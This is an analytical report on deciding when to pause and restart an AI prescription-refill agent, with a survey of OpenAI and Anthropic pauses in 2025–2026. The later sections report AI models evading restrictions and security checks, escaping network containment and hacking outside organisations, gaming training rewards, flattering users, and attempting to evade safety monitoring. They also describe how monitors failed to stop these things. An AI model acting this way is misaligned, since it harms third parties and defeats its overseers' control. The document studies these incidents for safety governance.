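The owners need to know how many cases without a serious error would justify moving to the next stage. A common shortcut is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event doesn't occur in n cases, its true rate is below 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 cases without a serious error, that upper limit is 0.3%, which is the refill agent's unacceptable rate.

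The rule follows from the chance of a clean run, which is (1 − error rate)ⁿ.

- At the unacceptable rate: 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%
- At the accepted rate: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An agent at the unacceptable rate would therefore pass only one time in 20. At 200 cases a week, the run takes five weeks. A clean run of 250 cases, the number of patients in Utah's first stage, would only put the rate below 1.2%. Owners can also choose another confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes. The refill agent would need about 770 clean cases for 90% confidence and 1,530 for 99%.

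An agent that makes one serious error per 1,000 requests, the rate the owners accept, fails this test 63% of the time, so it makes little sense to demand none in 1,000. Researchers studying a painkiller had a similar difficulty in *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*. If none of their 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, they could have concluded that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected some of these patients to develop liver problems regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group.

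The refill agent's owners can instead allow a few errors in a larger sample. In each test below, an agent that makes errors at the unacceptable rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed | Weeks at 200 a week | Chance that a sound agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5 | 37% |
| 1 | 1,600 | 8 | 52% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 13 | 74% |
| 5 | 3,600 | 18 | 84% |
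| 7 | 4,400 | 22 | 92% |

Thirteen weeks is a long time to keep most requests with staff. During silent running, though, the agent can draft renewals for all 2,000 weekly requests, so it would reach 2,600 cases in about nine days without exposing anyone to its errors. The group could run the larger test then and use the 200-a-week stages mainly to check what silent running leaves out. If the owners want to decide before a test reaches its planned size, they need a sequential test.

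A run with no detected errors also means little if nobody looked hard enough for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that anyone interpreting zero events should ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients were studied and for how long. If pharmacists recognise only 80% of serious errors, finding none in 1,000 cases puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at 0.375% instead of 0.3%. If they review only one case in five, the limit is 1.5%.

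The owners may be able to shorten the test by counting the agent's good record before the incident, if they are sure enough that the repaired version is at least as safe as the earlier one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) works through this problem for a self-driving car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The goal is to show with 95% confidence that the new version causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

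- If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further test miles.
- If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death.
- If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

Even slight doubt about the repair therefore matters a great deal, and more old evidence helps only up to a point. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car had completed 200 scenarios without failure in new conditions. Adding 1,000 scenarios from the old conditions raised confidence in its safety only from 84.4% to 89.9%. The example is about cars, but an update has just caused the refill agent to double 40 doses, so its owners should probably give its earlier record little weight.

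### When nobody finds the cause

Sometimes investigators can't reproduce the fault. The alarm may have been false, but the owners shouldn't assume so just because the search failed.

The team can first check how far the problem extends. If all the errors involved one clinic or one pharmacy's data, the agent could return for everyone else while clinicians keep handling the affected requests. If the errors have nothing in common, the team can either restore an earlier version or ask for stronger evidence that the current one is safe.

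The standard clean run isn't enough evidence to restart the agent, because the rule of three ignores the errors that caused the alarm. By the time of the alarm in the earlier example, the owners were 83% sure that the agent had deteriorated. If nothing about the agent has changed, 1,000 clean cases would lower that only to 39%, well above their 20% limit for pausing. They would need about 1,500 clean cases to reach that limit, or roughly five days of silent running at full volume.

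This calculation assumes a constant fault. If the errors came from a faulty monthly data import, five clean days between imports would not show that the fault was gone, so the silent run should cover at least one full cycle of any regular event. The owners should also shorten the first authorization, perhaps to 30 days, and keep a clinician's check on any drug that could cause severe harm. If the agent fails again and the cause is still unknown, they should consider withdrawing it permanently.

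### When the evaluator is biased

All these tests depend on an evaluator, human or automated, judging the agent's work correctly. Lonkar simulated what happens when the evaluator is too generous. The simulated agents proposed changes to themselves, but the medical group has the same problem when it decides whether to accept a repair.

Each simulated campaign had ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. A beneficial update raised the true score by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. To pass, an update had to show an improvement of at least 0.05 after allowing for sampling error. Lonkar ran 3,000 campaigns for each combination of sample size and evaluator bias, and compared two rules. The naive rule used the evaluator's scores without correction. The calibrated rule corrected them by the difference between the evaluator and a more reliable reference, measured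 on a separate sample.

When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25, the naive rule accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. (The other three probably had no harmful updates, since about one campaign in 1,024 would have ten beneficial updates.) The calibrated rule accepted no harmful updates. Increasing the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 observations didn't help the naive rule, because a harmful update still appeared to improve the score by 0.15 and the extra data only made that wrong estimate look more certain.

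With 5,000 observations in each sample, the calibrated rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the beneficial updates, while the naive rule accepted all of them. With 20,000 or more, both rules accepted all of them.

Calibration also failed when its sample was unrepresentative. In another test, the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25 in the main sample but by only 0.05 in the calibration sample. The calibrated rule then accepted a harmful update in each of the 3,000 campaigns. The refill agent's owners could make this mistake by checking a language-model grader on simple refills and then trusting it on complicated ones.

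The simulations used random numbers as scores, and no agent performed any tasks, so they don't show how biased real evaluators are or whether calibration would make a real agent safer. The results also depend on the values Lonkar chose. With a bias of 0.10 instead of 0.25, the naive rule accepted no harmful updates either. Lonkar acknowledges that the experiment is synthetic and that a study with real agents is still needed.

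The method would also be hard to use in a clinic. Lonkar's planning example needs 84,564 observations for each measure of the first update, which is 42 weeks of the refill agent's work. Of these, 67,651 are calibration cases, which would take pharmacists about 4,500 hours to judge at four minutes each. The medical group can still use the basic idea by having pharmacists grade a random sample of the cases the software grades, without seeing its grades.

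### Who should be independent of the pressure to restart

A pause takes 133 hours of clinicians' time a week from the medical group and may reduce the vendor's income. Both therefore have a reason to accept weak evidence that the agent is ready to restart. They could reclassify a serious error as minor, or repeat a failed test until the agent passes. An agent with the unacceptable error rate has a 5% chance of completing a single clean run, but a 14% chance of completing at least one in three attempts. The owners should therefore set the number of attempts in advance and record every failure.

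A vendor could also use a restart to add new features along with the repair. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned, according to TechTarget, of "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Vendors often want to expand what their tools do. Doctronic's founders, for example, told Fortune that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, if the refill system proved safe. The approver should authorise only the repair and treat anything else as a separate request.

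The people who classify errors and the person who approves the restart shouldn't have pay, budgets or targets that depend on the agent's use. Utah's pilot shows how difficult full independence can be. Its first results came from Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although the state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end the pilot, but it also runs the programme that hosts it. In its memorandum, the office gave the value of the pilot's data as one reason for not requiring Doctronic to obtain patients' full medical records.

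The office may still have judged the risks correctly. It kept the pilot in its first stage even after three months without a reported serious incident, because it thought more time was needed to draw firm conclusions. But an approver with no stake in the pilot's results would have been easier to trust.

Independence can also make an approver too cautious. They may expect blame if a restarted agent injures a patient, but none if patients run out of tablets during a long pause. The medical group could give the decision to a senior clinician outside the refill service and require a written reason for keeping the agent off as well as for restarting it. The refill manager should supply the figures on delays and staffing, but shouldn't take part in the decision.

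## Pauses and rollbacks by AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several decisions about when to stop an AI system and when to restart it, but what they stopped varies. Only a deployment pause is a production stop, like switching off the refill agent, because it takes away a model people are already using. A pause in training or testing delays the developer's own work, and a release pause keeps a new model from customers.

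### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline.

1. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out the update, and it finished on Friday.
2. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and user feedback, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the harm.
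3. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days, in which time the refill agent would handle about 1,430 requests.

VentureBeat (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints, including that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. Some of OpenAI's own testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

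The reassuring user trial may have had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and its user trials count the same kind of rating. Patients would probably also give high ratings to a refill agent that renewed everything they asked for. Owners need to monitor an agent with a different signal from the one they trained it on.

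OpenAI had a working earlier version to restore, so ChatGPT stayed available during the rollback. The rollback couldn't reverse anything users had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI didn't set a condition for bringing the update back, but it added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block future launches based on qualitative signals, even when the metrics look good.

### A model that only staff were using

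The second deployment pause affected OpenAI's own staff. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it also published them on a public website. In another, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and deliberately evaded a security check that had blocked it.

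OpenAI spotted these failures because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. It then paused access, though it hasn't published when the pause began or how long it lasted. Staff quickly closed the public submission, but people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite it.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

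This is fairly weak evidence for a restart. OpenAI gives no counts, it replayed the kind of incident that had prompted the safeguards, and it acknowledges that a replay won't always reproduce the original behaviour. The severity grades are also debatable, because in one missed case the actual harm was low but the potential harm was higher. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

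OpenAI does report no serious circumvention in the several weeks between the restart and its post.

### Two training pauses in two months

OpenAI's training pauses followed a much more serious incident. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Fortune (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

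OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that right after the incident, the company paused research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided separately when each workload could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results) on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited the attack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

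OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. The company wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended and that its safeguards worked, but it didn't say how much. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

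The August post also says that OpenAI's monitoring pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

A month later, on 20 September, an agent in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside service. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor raised an alert after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the automatic shutdown didn't work, and staff had to stop the run by hand.

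That is five times the 30-minute limit. The limit applies only to alerts of the highest priority, and it is unclear whether this was one, so OpenAI may not have broken its own rule. Mediafax says the monitor gave some similar cases a lower severity than OpenAI expected. Either way, the delay came after detection. Even if a pharmacist opened an alert within three minutes, the refill agent could send about 30 more renewals before anyone stopped it.

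OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In its incident report, OpenAI links this wider pause to the September incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

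This time OpenAI set a clearer condition for resuming. It said it would first confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October and that OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

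The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the day of the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause after that, so most of the work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

OpenAI restarted training with restrictions. It won't resume training the model involved and will use a new run instead, Mediafax reports. Its most advanced models now train without internet access. OpenAI will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but hasn't described those safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

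### Holding back a release

*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was slowing Astra's development and might release it late. Axios said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking abilities.

OpenAI did have a threshold for this decision. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

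- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release, with the most advanced hacking abilities initially limited to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits systems in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement gives no pass mark for either test, so outsiders can't tell whether an 85% refusal rate would also have been enough.

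OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No customer lost a service, because none had the model yet.

Astra's release safeguards could still interrupt other companies' systems in production. OpenAI monitors Astra in use and automatically halts activity that may be unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but if another company's software is using the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks. If the refill agent ran on such a model, it could stop partway through a request without crossing any of the medical group's own limits.

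### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review began on 23 July. That day, staff found signs that Claude models might have reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and they stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, they had found three incidents in which models broke into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

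The earliest incident dated from April, so it took about three months to find and less than a day to act on. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A limit on the error rate would not have triggered a stop here, since the refill agent's accepted rate of serious errors is 23 times as high. Anthropic in effect treated the first sign of a break-in as a stop event. It could stop before confirming anything because no patients or customers were waiting for the evaluations.

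Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that internal evaluations resumed with stronger isolation for high-risk tests and with a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Evaluations by outside partners resumed under new rules, including an isolation check before every evaluation. Both kinds of evaluation were running by 31 August, so neither pause lasted more than 39 days.

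For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review, and others pending an updated monitor.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had intervened twice without any outside incident. In February, it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments, because otherwise the model would probably have learned them again.

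In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and required each repaired one to pass a new review before reuse. Anthropic admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use longer.

To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model attacked other systems and tried to evade safety monitoring, while the same model without this training misbehaved less. The faults were far more concentrated than in ordinary training, so the experiment supports removing faulty environments but can't show how many are tolerable.

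### Did any pause follow a published number?

| Case | What stopped | Signal, and who noticed | Time to action | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Deployment of one version | Flattery; testers had doubts, then users complained | Two days from full rollout to first fix | Replaced by the earlier version | None stated |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026 | Deployment to staff | Unauthorised actions; OpenAI | Unpublished | Unpublished | Better results when replaying past failures |
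| OpenAI, August 2026 | Training | Attack disclosed by Hugging Face; OpenAI's tests of Astra | Four days from disclosure to tracing the attack | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | More evidence of safe behaviour |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use | Outside contact; OpenAI's monitor | About 2.5 hours for the first run | Up to 11 days | Gap closed and more red-teaming |
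| Astra, August 2026 | Release and some training | Hacking ability; OpenAI | Before release | 25 days until OpenAI cleared it | Safeguards sufficient under its framework |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Exceeding its scope; OpenAI's tests | Before release | Open-ended | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Training, with a rollback | Gaming of rewards; Anthropic | Unpublished | Three days of training discarded | Environments changed |
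| Anthropic's cyber evaluations, July 2026 | Testing | Break-ins; Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Same day, but three months after the first incident | At most 39 days | Better isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic's training environments, summer 2026 | Training | The same break-ins | Unpublished | Several weeks, some longer | Manual review or updated monitor |

None of these pauses appears to have followed a numerical threshold published beforehand. The Critical threshold comes closest, but its conditions are written in words, so people could disagree about how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a number, but it sets how quickly staff must respond, not how much bad behaviour justifies a pause.

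The lack of a numerical threshold hardly matters for break-ins, since one is enough to justify a pause or rollback. It mattered more for GPT-4o. Every model is sometimes too agreeable, so deciding how much is unacceptable requires a measurement and a limit, and OpenAI's launch process had neither. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable figures than to the testers' vague doubts.

The lengths of these pauses also give clinics little guidance, because pausing training delays a developer's work and costs it money, while pausing a clinical agent could leave a patient without insulin.

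### Written commitments and conduct

According to Axios, Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled back that promise in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

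That argument has some force, because a pause by the most careful developer doesn't stop the others. But a promise to pause is most needed when developers are competing, and it guarantees little if a company can drop it once keeping it becomes a disadvantage. Though no longer bound by its old pledge, Anthropic later stopped evaluations and some training, but only for weeks, and most other work continued. It is still unknown whether the company would accept a long pause that let a rival overtake it.

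In August, Anthropic distinguished decisions within a company, which it said it was already making, from slowing the whole field, which it said would require governments and industry to coordinate. It called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate such a slowdown as soon as possible.

OpenAI's commitments are also loosely worded. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that it would pace capabilities when needed to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, which lets the company decide when that is. It has partly acted on its commitments. It delayed Astra, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra fits its 2025 promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI is easier to hold to its 30-minute rule, because anyone can compare 30 minutes with two and a half hours.

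### Incidents that never led to a pause

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the two companies, which choose what to disclose and how to grade it. Outside checks have begun but are limited. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Anthropic has said that METR will review its incidents too.

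Nine cases from two companies are also too few to show which kinds of signal work best, and the cases aren't independent. Without OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic might not have searched its records when it did, because by its own account its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

The largest gap in the record is the pauses that should have happened but didn't. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents but has announced far fewer pauses. Some of those incidents may have been too minor to justify a pause, and one pause can cover many incidents, but outsiders can't check whether this explains the difference.

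In other cases, the company didn't know there was anything to stop. Mediafax reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September.
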